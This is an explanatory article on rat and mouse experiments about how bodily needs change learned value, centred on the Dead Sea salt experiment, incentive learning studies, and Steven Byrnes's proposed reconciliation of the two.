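# Incentive learning and the Dead Sea salt experiment: Steven Byrnes's puzzle about how brains compute value

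## Why did salt-deprived rats want a cue that had always meant a disgusting taste?

How much an animal wants something depends partly on what it has learned and partly on the state of its body. These influences are hard to separate because most animals have eaten both when hungry and when full. The Dead Sea salt experiment separated them using a bodily need that the rats had never felt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that a metal lever and a sound came just before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then made the rats short of sodium. The rats went to the lever and gnawed it, although they had not yet tasted salt in this state and had only ever found the salty water disgusting.

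Other experiments seem to conflict with the salt result, because thirsty rats did not work harder for sugar water until they had drunk it while thirsty. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, Steven Byrnes asked how one brain could produce both findings. He is interested in the neuroscience of motivation because he wonders how people might control the motivations of a future AI that works like a brain. The salt result had puzzled psychologists well before his post.

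### Cues, actions and two kinds of value

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, which arrives whatever the animal does. In instrumental conditioning, it learns that its own action, such as pressing a lever, produces the outcome. The salt experiment was Pavlovian even though its cue was a lever, because pressing the lever did nothing. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, think the rats would probably have kept approaching the sugar lever even if that had meant getting less sugar, and kept avoiding the salt lever even if that had meant getting more salt.

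Experimenters use an extinction test to find out what an animal has already learned. They present the cue or the lever but withhold the outcome. If the rats had received salt during the test, they could have discovered that it now tasted good, and that would have affected their behaviour.

The remaining distinction comes from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of learning from reward. A model-free value is a single stored number, built up from past rewards, that estimates how good or bad an outcome is but holds no information about what the outcome is. A model-based value is an estimate the animal works out at the time from its knowledge of which outcome will follow. Model-free values are quick to use but slow to change. Model-based values can shift as soon as circumstances do, but computing them takes effort, which grows steeply with the number of steps the animal has to look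 ahead. Dayan and Berridge note that most theorists before 2014 took Pavlovian learning to be purely model-free.

### The experiment

The behavioural study used 12 female rats. Rats will not usually drink very salty water, so Robinson and Berridge squirted it into their mouths through an implanted tube. The water was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater. Before each squirt, a lever came out of the wall and a sound played, which together formed the salt cue. A different lever on the opposite wall, with its own sound, came before a squirt of 17% sugar solution. A third lever was not paired with either solution.

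Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sucrose lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

Then, one night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs. Furosemide makes the body shed sodium, and deoxycorticosterone (DOCA) mimics a hormone that the body releases when sodium runs low. By the next day the rats had a strong salt appetite. "Instant" in the paper's title refers to the rats' first encounter with the cue that day, not the injection. The appetite had all night to build, and the experiment didn't measure how fast it developed.

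The researchers first tested the cues without any squirts. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. The percentage is so large because they had been avoiding the lever, so it is better read as a change from almost never pressing it to pressing it often. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out. The rats' behaviour towards the sucrose lever did not change, and they kept ignoring the control lever.

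An earlier screening had sorted most of the rats into those that approach a cue for food and those that go to the food dish instead. Both types showed the reversal. More than 80% of the animals also made small mouth and tongue movements towards the end of the salt cue, like those rats make when something tastes good.

The researchers brought back the salty squirts only after this. The rats now reacted to the taste mostly with pleasure. Tasting it did not make the cue any more attractive than it already was, which suggests that their first reaction to the cue was not tentative. That night the rats drank 20.67 ml of a weaker, 3% salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state, so the drugs had clearly produced a salt appetite.

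Five days later, with their sodium restored, the rats were much less attracted to the salt cue and partly returned to avoiding it. This reversal is weaker evidence than the original one. The rats had not tasted the 9% solution again, but they had free access to salt for days while their appetite for it faded, which gave them some chance to learn.

Robinson and Berridge caution that training with the sucrose lever may have taught the rats that a metal lever can be attractive, which would have made it easier for them to treat the salt lever that way. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the control lever was also metal and did not become more attractive. Still, a group with no sucrose training would have shown how much that training contributed.

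Older studies had found that sodium-depleted rats drank more of an almond or banana flavour that had once accompanied salt, and returned to places where they had encountered salt. But a rat might return to such a place just to relieve an unpleasant craving. Gnawing a lever that is not salty and delivers nothing looks more like attraction to the cue itself. Berridge calls this motivational pull incentive salience, or "wanting", and distinguishes it from the pleasure of consuming the outcome.

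In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. Rats that met the salt cue during their first salt appetite had far more Fos than rats in a normal state. The rise was 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that helps turn reward into action. It was over 600% in part of the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens, and over 450% in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. Salt appetite without the cue produced smaller increases in fewer places. Fos also rose by over 333% in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that many researchers connect with judging outcomes. The paper's summary lists this region among those activated, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). The groups were small, with some comparisons resting on about seven animals,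 judging by the reported degrees of freedom. Rats that saw the cue were presumably also chewing it, so some of the activity may reflect chewing rather than wanting.

### Why a stored value cannot do this

Suppose training has left the salt cue with a model-free value of −2, on a scale where 0 is indifference. The standard rule for updating such a number is temporal-difference learning:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

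V is the cue's stored value, r is the reward just received, V′ is the stored value of the next situation, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the speed of learning. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the animal expected and what it got.

This rule has no term for sodium, so on the day of the test the stored value is still −2, and the rat should back away as it did before. The extinction trials can't explain the change either. With no squirt, r is 0, and the value rises from −2 towards 0. If α is 0.1 and nothing else follows the cue, ten trials bring it to about −0.7. The rat would dislike the lever less, but it would never come to like it, let alone chew it on the first trial.

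One might try to save the model-free account by giving the rat a separate stored value for each bodily state. But these rats had never been short of sodium, so the entry for that state would be blank, which predicts indifference at best. Or perhaps sodium shortage makes a rat more vigorous in everything it does. Then it should have fled the salt lever with more energy, and the sucrose lever should have drawn it more strongly too. (The rats were already so keen on the sucrose lever that a small increase might not have shown.)

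### The kappa formula

Four years before the lever experiment, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed a way to get from an old stored value to a new want. They keep the learned value as it is and adjust it, at the moment the animal meets the cue, by a factor κ (kappa) that stands for the current state of the body. The adjustment comes in two versions:

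Multiplicative: Ṽ = κr + γV′

Additive: Ṽ = r + ln κ + γV′

Ṽ is the cue's incentive salience at that moment, r is the learned value of the reward paired with the cue, and γV′ is the discounted value of anything later. κ is always positive. It equals 1 when the body is in the same state as during training, rises above 1 with appetite and falls below 1 with satiety.

If we ignore anything later, a cue with a learned value of −2 stays at −2 when κ is 1, because ln κ is 0. When κ is 55, ln κ is about 4, so the cue's value rises to about +2. The multiplicative version would give −110, which is still negative because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the aversive cue levels off at −1.3, so with natural logarithms it becomes attractive once κ passes about 3.7.

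Letting κ go negative would flip the sign, but Zhang and colleagues reasonably object that it would also reverse the order of the values. If three salt solutions have learned values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the nastiest one the nicest. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the order, and they argue that this is closer to what happens when a whole family of tastes changes from bad to good.

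Their evidence came from recordings in the ventral pallidum. Rats learned that one tone preceded sugar and another preceded the triple-seawater salt solution, and at first the neurons fired strongly only to the sugar tone. After the rats were first depleted of sodium, and before they tasted salt again, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone. A rat cannot approach or chew a tone, so these recordings partly answer the worry about the Fos results. But they do not show that the cue's value changed from negative to positive, because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. Zhang and colleagues concede that the multiplicative version might fit the firing just as well. The evidence for a change of sign comes from the lever experiment, in which rats went from avoiding the lever to approaching it.

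The formula needs a separate κ for each appetite, or else a shortage of sodium would also raise the value of the sugar cue. Dayan and Berridge object that to apply the salt κ to the salt cue, the brain must have some record that this cue is about salt, and a model-free value contains no such record. The brain must also separate the reward that comes right after the cue from all later reward, but the stored total combines the two. The formula therefore relies on knowledge that a model-free learner lacks. Berridge had helped write the formula, which adds some weight to the objection. The formula describes the size of the change but not the process that produces it. Also, nobody measured κ independently, and in the additive version some value of κ will fit any change.

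### Recalling the taste

Dayan and Berridge propose that the cue makes the rat's brain predict a salty taste, which it then values according to the body's current state. They write the reward as a function r(s, m) of the situation s and the motivational state m. The rat has learned that the salt cue leads to a salty taste. If r(salty taste, normal) is −2 and r(salty taste, short of sodium) is +2, the cue's value changes from negative to positive without relearning when the rat becomes short of sodium. The sugar cue keeps its value because it leads to a taste whose value doesn't depend on sodium, and the control lever keeps its value because it leads to no taste. This explains why the change was immediate and limited to the salt cue.

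The recall need not involve anything like deliberate planning. Dayan and Berridge point to Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory machinery as the outcome it predicts. The mouth movements fit this idea rather well, since the rats responded to a lever and a sound a little as though they had salt on their tongues.

The source of the +2 is unclear, because a model-based system would ordinarily take an outcome's value from memory, and these rats had only nasty memories of intense salt. Dayan and Berridge admit that nobody had yet worked out a full algorithm. They suggest that evolution may have built in the valuation of some basic needs, below the level of the cortex. They cite a 1982 finding that rats without a neocortex could still revalue what they had learned about salt when a new salt appetite set in. That finding also makes the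 doubtful orbitofrontal reading matter less. The lower brainstem does not seem to be sufficient on its own, either. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review by Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018) of how bodily needs affect dopamine, reports that rats whose forebrain had been disconnected did not respond to sodium depletion with greater intake or more signs of pleasure at the taste. Together, the two findings point to structures between the lower brainstem and the neocortex.

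### Dopamine and later models

Dayan and Berridge guessed from the Fos results that the salt cue might also trigger a much larger release of dopamine in the new state. A later experiment tested something close to this, and its results did not fit their guess well. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured brief bursts of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while delivering strong salt solution into rats' mouths. Rats that had never tasted such a solution before showed a burst only if they were short of sodium, as an inborn valuation of the taste would predict.

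As Hsu and colleagues describe the results, rats that had learned the cue only while their sodium was normal showed no dopamine response to it, even when they were later tested while depleted. Rats trained while depleted did show one, but it disappeared when their sodium returned to normal. Cone and colleagues concluded that dopamine responses to the cue require extensive experience with salt while it is pleasant.

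This does not challenge the behaviour Robinson and Berridge saw in their rats, but it counts against the idea that the new wanting depends on a burst of dopamine at the cue. The Fos data are weaker evidence for that idea than they look, because Fos builds up slowly and finding it in the ventral tegmental area does not by itself show that the active neurons there were dopamine neurons. Something other than dopamine could carry the signal to the ventral pallidum, or slower changes in dopamine might matter more than bursts. The obvious test would be to record dopamine during the lever procedure itself.

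Newer studies have mostly recorded responses to the taste of salt rather than to a cue that predicts it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) tracked dopamine neurons in six rats with and without a sodium shortage, but a single tone preceded both sugar and salt, so the study cannot isolate a response to a cue for salt. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) followed depleted rats as squirts of salt solution gradually met their need. The dopamine response to the taste fell sharply just before the rats stopped showing appetite for it, and only once they had received about as much sodium as depletion typically removes. The brain's valuation of the taste therefore seems to closely track the body's actual need, as Dayan and Berridge's r(s, m) requires. Neither study shows how a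 cue could draw on that valuation before the rat's first good taste of salt.

Recent models differ on the same point. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) makes the usefulness of salt depend directly on the body's sodium level, so salt can be attractive or aversive, and its account of salt appetite includes animals that have never been deprived before. In the simulations of *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), by contrast, rats learn what a salty taste is worth by licking. When half of what tastes salty is lithium chloride, which does nothing for a sodium shortage, the simulated rats learn to value the taste at about half of sodium's true worth. Such learning may well refine the valuation later, but it cannot explain the first approach to the lever, because those rats had not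 yet tasted salt while depleted.

The brain might also use something between a single stored value and a model of what leads to what. It might store several predictions for each cue, one for each attribute of the outcome, and learn them all by the same simple error correction. After 50 pairings at a learning rate of 0.1, the salt cue's prediction of "salty" would be 0.99 out of 1, and its prediction of "sweet" would be 0. The cue's current value would then be the sum of these predictions, each multiplied by the weight the body currently gives that attribute. For the salt cue, this would be about −2 on an ordinary day and about +2 when sodium is short. A learner like this never has to look ahead, yet it reverses on the first trial just as Dayan and Berridge's does, and the results of the lever experiment are consistent with both. In either case, the weight on saltiness has to turn positive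 the first time the body runs short of sodium, and nothing the rats had learned about the lever could have produced that change.

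## Why did thirsty rats not work harder for sugar water?

In experiments published in 1988 and 1989, Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found that whether thirst makes a rat work harder for a drink it already knows depends on what the rat has drunk before. If a new bodily need can change the value of a taste at once, thirst alone ought to be enough. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) describe the design in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned a sucrose solution and the other food pellets. Sugar water is both food and drink, so hungry rats will work for it, but to a thirsty rat it should be worth much more than a dry pellet.

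Dickinson and Dawson then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and gave them an extinction test. The rats worked harder for sugar water than for pellets only if they had already consumed both while thirsty, in sessions with no lever or chain. Without that experience, it made no difference which reward the lever had earned. Both groups had the same lever training, so ignorance of what the lever did can't explain the difference. The inexperienced rats seemed not to know how good sugar water is when one is thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson called the missing step incentive learning, which means learning what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

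Lopez and colleagues tested the same idea by reducing thirst. Their 32 rats first drank a flavoured sugar or starch solution, half while thirsty and half while sated with water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for it. Before the extinction test, half the rats in each group drank as much water as they liked. The table gives each group's lever presses in the test as a percentage of its presses in the last training session.

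| First drank the solution while | State at test | Pressing with no reward | Pressing once the solution returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% | 77% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

The rats in the second row were no longer thirsty, but they pressed as if they were, because they had never drunk the solution while sated. The statistical evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. The paper's main test compares the 40% group with the other three combined, and the difference is reliable (p < .05). But 40% is not far below 53%, so much of the difference comes from the 107% group. Incentive learning doesn't explain why those rats would press more than thirsty ones, and that excess was not statistically reliable.

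Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, tested the opposite shift by training sated rats and testing some of them thirsty, with seven rats per group. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty. The group without that experience had pressed slowest in training, at 4.2 presses a minute against 6.2 for the experienced group, but the result held after a statistical correction for training rates. When pressing produced the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed hard for it, so it was evidently just as rewarding to the inexperienced rats once they had some.

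The inexperienced rats in that study had also been thirsty several times before and had quenched their thirst with plain water. So they knew about thirst and drinking, but they didn't apply that knowledge to the flavoured solution.

### The lever and the flap

Bernard Balleine had reported the same pattern for hunger in 1992. Rats that learned to press for pellets while hungry kept pressing at the same rate when full, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while full. Rats trained while full pressed no faster when hungry, unless they had eaten the pellets while hungry.

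To collect a pellet, though, a rat also had to push open a flap over the food magazine, the recess where pellets arrive. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* quotes Dickinson and Balleine's 2002 review, which reports that rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but did not go into the magazine. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but went into the magazine often. The change in hunger immediately affected how the rats responded to the flap, but not how often they pressed the lever.

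One possible reason is that the flap smelled of food. Another is that going to a place where food appears is a Pavlovian response, which rats would make whether or not it helped. In 1995, Balleine, Garner, Gonzalez and Dickinson followed this up by making rats perform two actions in sequence, a chain pull and a lever press, before any food came. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, say that the action nearer the food adjusted at once and only the farther one needed incentive learning. Byrnes says that tasting affected the near action slightly and the far action more. This difference matters because if the near action were purely Pavlovian, tasting should not have affected it at all.

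Daw and colleagues regard both actions in the sequence as unambiguously instrumental, but the last one may not be. Whatever the rat handles just before food arrives is also a cue for food, and the rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment gnawed a lever that did nothing. A better test would be to make the last action cancel the food. If rats kept performing it anyway, it would be a Pavlovian response that looks like a chosen action.

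### The dispute over dilute sugar

Some researchers found that thirsty rats did not need to taste the sugar water first. Byrnes recounts from the 2002 review that Shipley and Colwill (1996) tried to reproduce the thirst result with more dilute sugar water, and their rats revalued it immediately. Dickinson and Balleine then tried dilute sugar water and also saw rats adjust without tasting it first.

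Their explanation was that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water to a rat. Laboratory rats have drunk plain water when thirsty many times, so they had in effect done their incentive learning before the experiment began. There is some independent support for this explanation, which could otherwise look like a rescue after the fact. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) cites work by Changizi and colleagues, who found that young rats deprived of food did not look for it unless they had previously eaten while deprived. The same researchers reported similar evidence for thirst and water. If rats have to learn even that water is good when they are thirsty, they could well apply that lesson to something that tastes like water.

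The flavoured solutions also fit this explanation. Lopez and Paredes-Olay used 20% sucrose with bitter quinine, or 10% maltodextrin (a starch product) with lemon juice, neither of which is easy to mistake for water. If Dickinson and Balleine's reply is right, adding a strong flavour to the dilute sugar water, without making it any sweeter, should bring back the need to taste it while thirsty.

### Tasting without learning

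A more recent study separated enjoying a taste in a new state from learning its value in that state. Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, trained mice to press a left lever for access to a right lever, which delivered 20% sugar solution, and measured presses on the left lever. Some mice learned the task after only two hours without food. The researchers then withheld food from these mice for 16 hours and gave them about 30 free deliveries of the sugar solution over an hour. The next day, again after 16 hours without food, the mice had a five-minute test without reward.

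The hungrier mice licked more at the free sugar and pressed more at the test than they had before. They also pressed more if they had gotten the sugar somewhere other than the training box, but not if they had spent the hour in the box without sugar. When the researchers reduced hunger instead, mice that had tasted sugar while less hungry pressed less.

The researchers then used an engineered receptor and a drug to quiet neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex during the free-sugar session only. Mice that had become hungrier still licked more, as untreated mice did. But the next day, with the cortex working normally, the 17 treated mice pressed no more than mice whose hunger had not changed. When their presses earned sugar again, they pressed more. Apparently they could taste that sugar had become better but did not store that fact for later use.

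The results for reduced hunger are slightly less clear, because treated mice whose hunger had stayed the same also pressed slightly less than in training. A further experiment used light to quiet the cortex just as mice drank. Six of eight treated mice showed less adjustment than their paired controls, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.14). The evidence that the cortex is needed at the moment of drinking is weaker than the evidence that it is needed during the session. Either way, learning about sugar seems to need a part of the brain that rats apparently don't need for revaluing salt, since rats with no neocortex could still revalue it.

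### Learning a goal's value from pleasure

Dickinson and Balleine think lever pressing depends on two pieces of knowledge, which action leads to which outcome and how good that outcome is. One can write the value of an action as

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o, m)

P(o | a) is the probability that action a produces outcome o, and u(o, m) is the value the animal assigns to that outcome in bodily state m. Suppose a hungry rat values sugar water and pellets at 5 each. When it becomes thirsty for the first time since encountering them, it hasn't learned what either is worth when thirsty, so it keeps using 5 for both and has no reason to prefer the lever that delivers sugar water. If it has already consumed both while thirsty and now values sugar water at 8 and pellets at 2 in that state, it will press the lever as soon as it is thirsty again.

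So model-based control does not guarantee immediate revaluation, because a rat can know that the lever brings sugar water and still use an out-of-date value for sugar water.

On this theory, the entry comes from the pleasure or disgust the animal feels when it consumes the outcome. In a recent version, Burton and Balleine propose that the brain's record of a Pavlovian outcome connects directly to systems for hunger, thirst and other needs, whereas the record of an instrumental goal connects to them only through the emotional response to consuming it. They cite similar findings for warmth, sexual rewards and foods associated with illness.

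Byrnes retells an example from Dickinson's own life. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the melons, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. When he set out, his body had already linked watermelon with sickness, but the link had not yet changed his goal. The story illustrates the theory well, but a single anecdote is weak evidence for it.

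The mouse results fit this account, provided that feeling a change in pleasure and storing it are separate steps. It would count against the account if an animal learned the new value even though its enjoyment of the taste had not changed, or if a clearly instrumental action adjusted before the animal had consumed the outcome, or anything like it, in the new state. The near action in the 1995 study may already be an example of the second. Calling that action Pavlovian would reconcile it with the account, but only if there is evidence for the label besides the fact that the action adjusted.

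### Planning versus habit

Daw, Niv and Dayan instead think the inexperienced rat can already work out that sugar water should be better when it is thirsty, but isn't sure enough of this to act on it.

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain has a model-based planning system and a model-free habit system. Both estimate the value of each action, and the animal uses whichever estimate is more certain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it has the advantage early in training. But its errors build up with each step it looks ahead, which favours habit for actions farther from the reward.

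An example with made-up numbers shows how this could produce incentive learning. The planner's uncertainty starts at 0.010 for opening the flap and 0.020 for pressing the lever, which is one step farther from the food. The habit system's uncertainty is 0.025 for both, so the planner, which has the lower uncertainty, controls both actions. When the rat's bodily state changes, the planner revises the value of the food, but its uncertainty rises by 0.010 for each action because the rat has never eaten that food in this state. The habit system has no record of which food is involved, so its uncertainty stays at 0.025. The planner still controls the flap, where its uncertainty is now 0.020, but its uncertainty for the lever is 0.030, so the habit system takes over and the rat presses at its old rate. Eating the food in the new state removes the extra uncertainty and gives the planner back control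 of the lever.

This account has the advantage of explaining the flap, the lever and the action sequence without a separate Pavlovian system, but it fits Dickinson and Dawson's original experiment less well. Daw and colleagues hold that planning is strongest when there are several actions and outcomes, and that such tasks reduce the need to taste the outcome again. Dickinson and Dawson's rats had two actions and two outcomes, but they still needed to taste the outcome again. Training was also short in the thirst study by Lopez and colleagues, with only four half-hour sessions of lever pressing, so one would expect planning to be clearly favored there.

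Like Dayan and Berridge's account of salt, the theory leaves open where the planner gets a value for something the animal has never consumed in its present state.

Daw and colleagues suggested an experiment that could decide between the theories. Researchers would disable the habit system, for example by damaging the brain regions it needs, then change the animal's bodily state and test it before it tastes the outcome again. If Daw and colleagues are right, lever pressing should adjust immediately, but if Dickinson and Balleine are right, the animal should still need to taste the outcome first, because the goal's value itself is out of date.

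### Where the two experiments conflict

The salt-deprived rats and the inexperienced thirsty rats had both learned about an outcome in one bodily state and had never consumed it in the state that made it more valuable. Yet only the salt-deprived rats acted on the new value before tasting the outcome again. Their approach to the lever suggests that an animal does not always have to consume something in a new state to learn its worth there. But bodily needs do not seem to directly set the value of whatever an animal expects, because then the thirsty rats would have changed their behavior too.

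Dickinson and Balleine (1994) had already argued, in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, that cues can motivate an animal according to its current state without prior experience of the outcome in that state, but the goals of actions cannot. This distinction fits both results, because the salt experiment tested the response to a cue and the sugar water experiment tested lever pressing. The experiments also differ in other ways that could matter. One used salt and the other sugar water. The salt cue ended just as the squirt arrived, while a rat that pressed the lever still had to collect its drink. The salty water went from disgusting to attractive, whereas sugar water only went from good to better. Robinson and Berridge noted the conflict with incentive learning in their 2013 paper, eleven years before Byrnes took it up.

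## How does Byrnes explain both results, and does the explanation hold?

Byrnes thinks that a new bodily need can change what an animal wants without any relevant experience, but only if the animal expects the outcome almost at once. If the outcome is further off, the animal must already have learned what it is worth in that state. The salt cue led straight to a squirt of salt water, so the rats could want it immediately. The lever in the thirst experiment was several steps away from a drink.

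### Predictions and innate rules

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns within the animal's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem is the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes thinks contain innate rules about what is good or bad. The cortex produces a "thought", his term for whatever the animal is perceiving, doing and planning. Other parts of the Learning Subsystem, mostly in and around the striatum, turn the thought into predictions and send them to the Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem sends back a signal called valence. Positive valence makes the animal pursue the thought, and negative valence makes the animal drop it.

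One of these predictions is the valence prediction, a learned guess at the valence the thought will receive. The Steering Subsystem can return this guess as the actual valence. Hundreds of others are visceral predictions, each a guess that a specific bodily event, such as tasting salt or feeling sick, is about to happen. Byrnes estimates that in rodents the valence prediction takes up perhaps 20% of the striatum and closely related structures, while each visceral prediction takes up a tiny fraction of 1%.

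The Steering Subsystem has no other information about what is coming, apart from raw sensations such as smells. It may contain a rule like "if the body is short of sodium and salt is about to arrive, return positive valence", but it can apply the rule only when it receives a prediction of salt. Byrnes is not surprised that such a rule is innate, because a sodium shortage can kill an animal before it learns what to eat by trial and error.

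This gives two routes to revaluation. In the learned route, the bodily state changes the prediction. Feelings of thirst are part of the thought, so a rat that has enjoyed sugar water while thirsty will predict a higher valence for "thirsty, and about to get sugar water". In the innate route, the prediction stays the same, but the Steering Subsystem gives it a different valence.

In the Dead Sea salt experiment, training has taught the rat to predict the taste of salt when the salt cue appears, and it makes the same prediction on the day of the test. But its body is now short of sodium, so the innate rule returns positive valence. The rat goes to the lever, so this positive valence has to outweigh the negative valence prediction left over from training. Byrnes's account is much like a learner that stores a separate prediction for each attribute of an outcome and weights them by the state of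 the body, except that Byrnes says where the weights are and where they came from.

A thirsty rat that has only had sugar water while hungry knows that the lever leads to sugar water, but its valence prediction has never been trained on sugar water and thirst together. The rat may well have an innate rule that drinking is good when thirsty, but that rule is in a part of the brain that doesn't have access to what the rat knows about the lever. When the rat thinks about pressing the lever, no strong prediction of drinking reaches the Steering Subsystem, so the rule isn't triggered.

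Byrnes says his account of how valence predictions form basically agrees with Dickinson and Balleine's theory, with pleasure providing the feedback. He mainly adds the innate route and an explanation of when it fails. He thanks Dickinson for "devastatingly criticizing" an early draft, but that draft had a somewhat different thesis, so we can infer little about Dickinson's view of the published version.

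### How quickly the predictions fade

Byrnes proposes that visceral predictions fade to near zero a few seconds or steps back from the outcome, especially if something distracts the animal, while valence predictions reach much further back. He gives no equations, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose each step back from the outcome multiplies a visceral prediction by 0.2 and a valence prediction by 0.9. The relevant innate rule adds 5 times the visceral prediction when the body is in need. Sugar water has a learned value of 5, which rises to 8 once the rat has drunk it while thirsty.

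| What the rat is considering | Steps to outcome | Learned valence | Added by innate rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt cue, short of sodium | 0 | −2.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Flap, thirsty, inexperienced | 1 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| Lever, thirsty, inexperienced | 3 | 3.65 | 0.04 | 3.69 |
| Lever, thirsty, experienced | 3 | 5.83 | 0.04 | 5.87 |

Thirst raises the flap's value from 4.50 to 5.50 but barely changes the lever's until the rat has drunk sugar water while thirsty. So one assumption about fading can explain the results for the salt cue, the flap and the lever.

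Some independent evidence supports it. In Pavlovian experiments, animals learn much less about a cue that ends a few seconds before the outcome. Byrnes also points to clicker training, where a fraction of a second's delay between a pet's action and the click matters.

But the salt cue lasted eight seconds, which isn't obviously shorter than a walk from a lever to a drink. Byrnes counts this as no delay, because the cue was still on when the squirt arrived and the rat could generalise from the last moment of the cue to the first. That is reasonable, but it means his explanation depends more on the gap after the cue than on the total time. One could test it by ending the salt cue five seconds before the squirt. If Byrnes is right, newly depleted rats should be much less attracted to the cue.

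A reader of the post objected that the "time constant" of a prediction could mean several things. It could be how far back in time the brain assigns credit when salt arrives, or how quickly a prediction spreads to earlier events over the course of training. It could also be how strong the prediction of a distant outcome is once training is complete, or how far away the animal imagines the outcome to be. A small predictor might also just be bad at recognising complicated plans. These would have different effects in the lab. If the prediction of drinking merely spreads slowly, then longer training should eventually let thirsty rats adjust their lever pressing without a taste. If it has a fixed limit, no amount of training will help. (Long training can also turn pressing into a habit, which would make the result hard to read.)

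Byrnes weakened the claim in January 2026. He had used Dickinson's watermelon story as an example of nausea that appears only at close range. But after Dickinson gagged on the melon, even the distant idea of eating one would presumably have made his stomach churn, so some human visceral predictions must work at longer range than Byrnes had said. He suggests two possible explanations. The brain may have several predictors of nausea, one of which can train another. Or imagination may produce only some of the brain signals that occur in real experience, and eating the melon may have taught Dickinson's brain to predict nausea from those.

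Byrnes still holds that valence predictions generally reach further than visceral ones. But if tasting something can extend the reach of a visceral prediction, incentive learning might sometimes work by giving the innate rules better information, as well as by changing the valence prediction. These two mechanisms would be hard to tell apart by counting lever presses.

### When salt-deprived rats pressed a lever

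The hardest case for Byrnes is an experiment in which rats adjusted their lever pressing without tasting the outcome in the new state. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes the original version, which Krieckhaus and Wolf published in 1968. They trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever. Three groups earned solutions of different sodium salts, and the others earned potassium chloride, calcium chloride or plain water. They then depleted all six groups of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked, and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered anything. The rats that had earned sodium pressed two to three times as much as the others. Rats that had earned sodium but were not depleted showed no such increase.

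The rats seem to have remembered how to get sodium and used that memory as soon as they needed some, which thirsty rats failed to do with sugar water. This is a problem for Dickinson and Balleine as well as for Byrnes, because the rats were pressing a lever and had never consumed salt while short of sodium.

Dickinson and Nicholas followed this up in 1983. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the salt door, while the water door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, the lever opened the water door and the salt door opened by itself. Both doors opened equally often. The researchers then sealed the doors, disconnected the lever and gave the rats a salt appetite.

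The rats pressed the lever more because they were short of sodium, and more if they had drunk salt water more often in training. But rats whose lever had opened the salt door pressed about as much as rats whose lever had never produced salt water. If the rats had been pressing to get salt, the first group should have pressed more.

Byrnes thinks the cage made the rats expect salt. They had been in the cage whenever they drank salt water, so there was no delay between the two. In the new state, this weak expectation led the Steering Subsystem to return positive valence for whatever the rat was thinking of doing, and a rat in a cage with a lever is likely to think of pressing it.

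Psychologists already knew of a similar effect called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which a cue for a reward makes an animal work harder at an action that was never paired with the cue. Dayan and Berridge distinguish a specific form, in which the cue boosts actions that earn the same reward, from a general form, in which it also boosts actions that earn other rewards. Equal pressing in the two groups looks like the general form.

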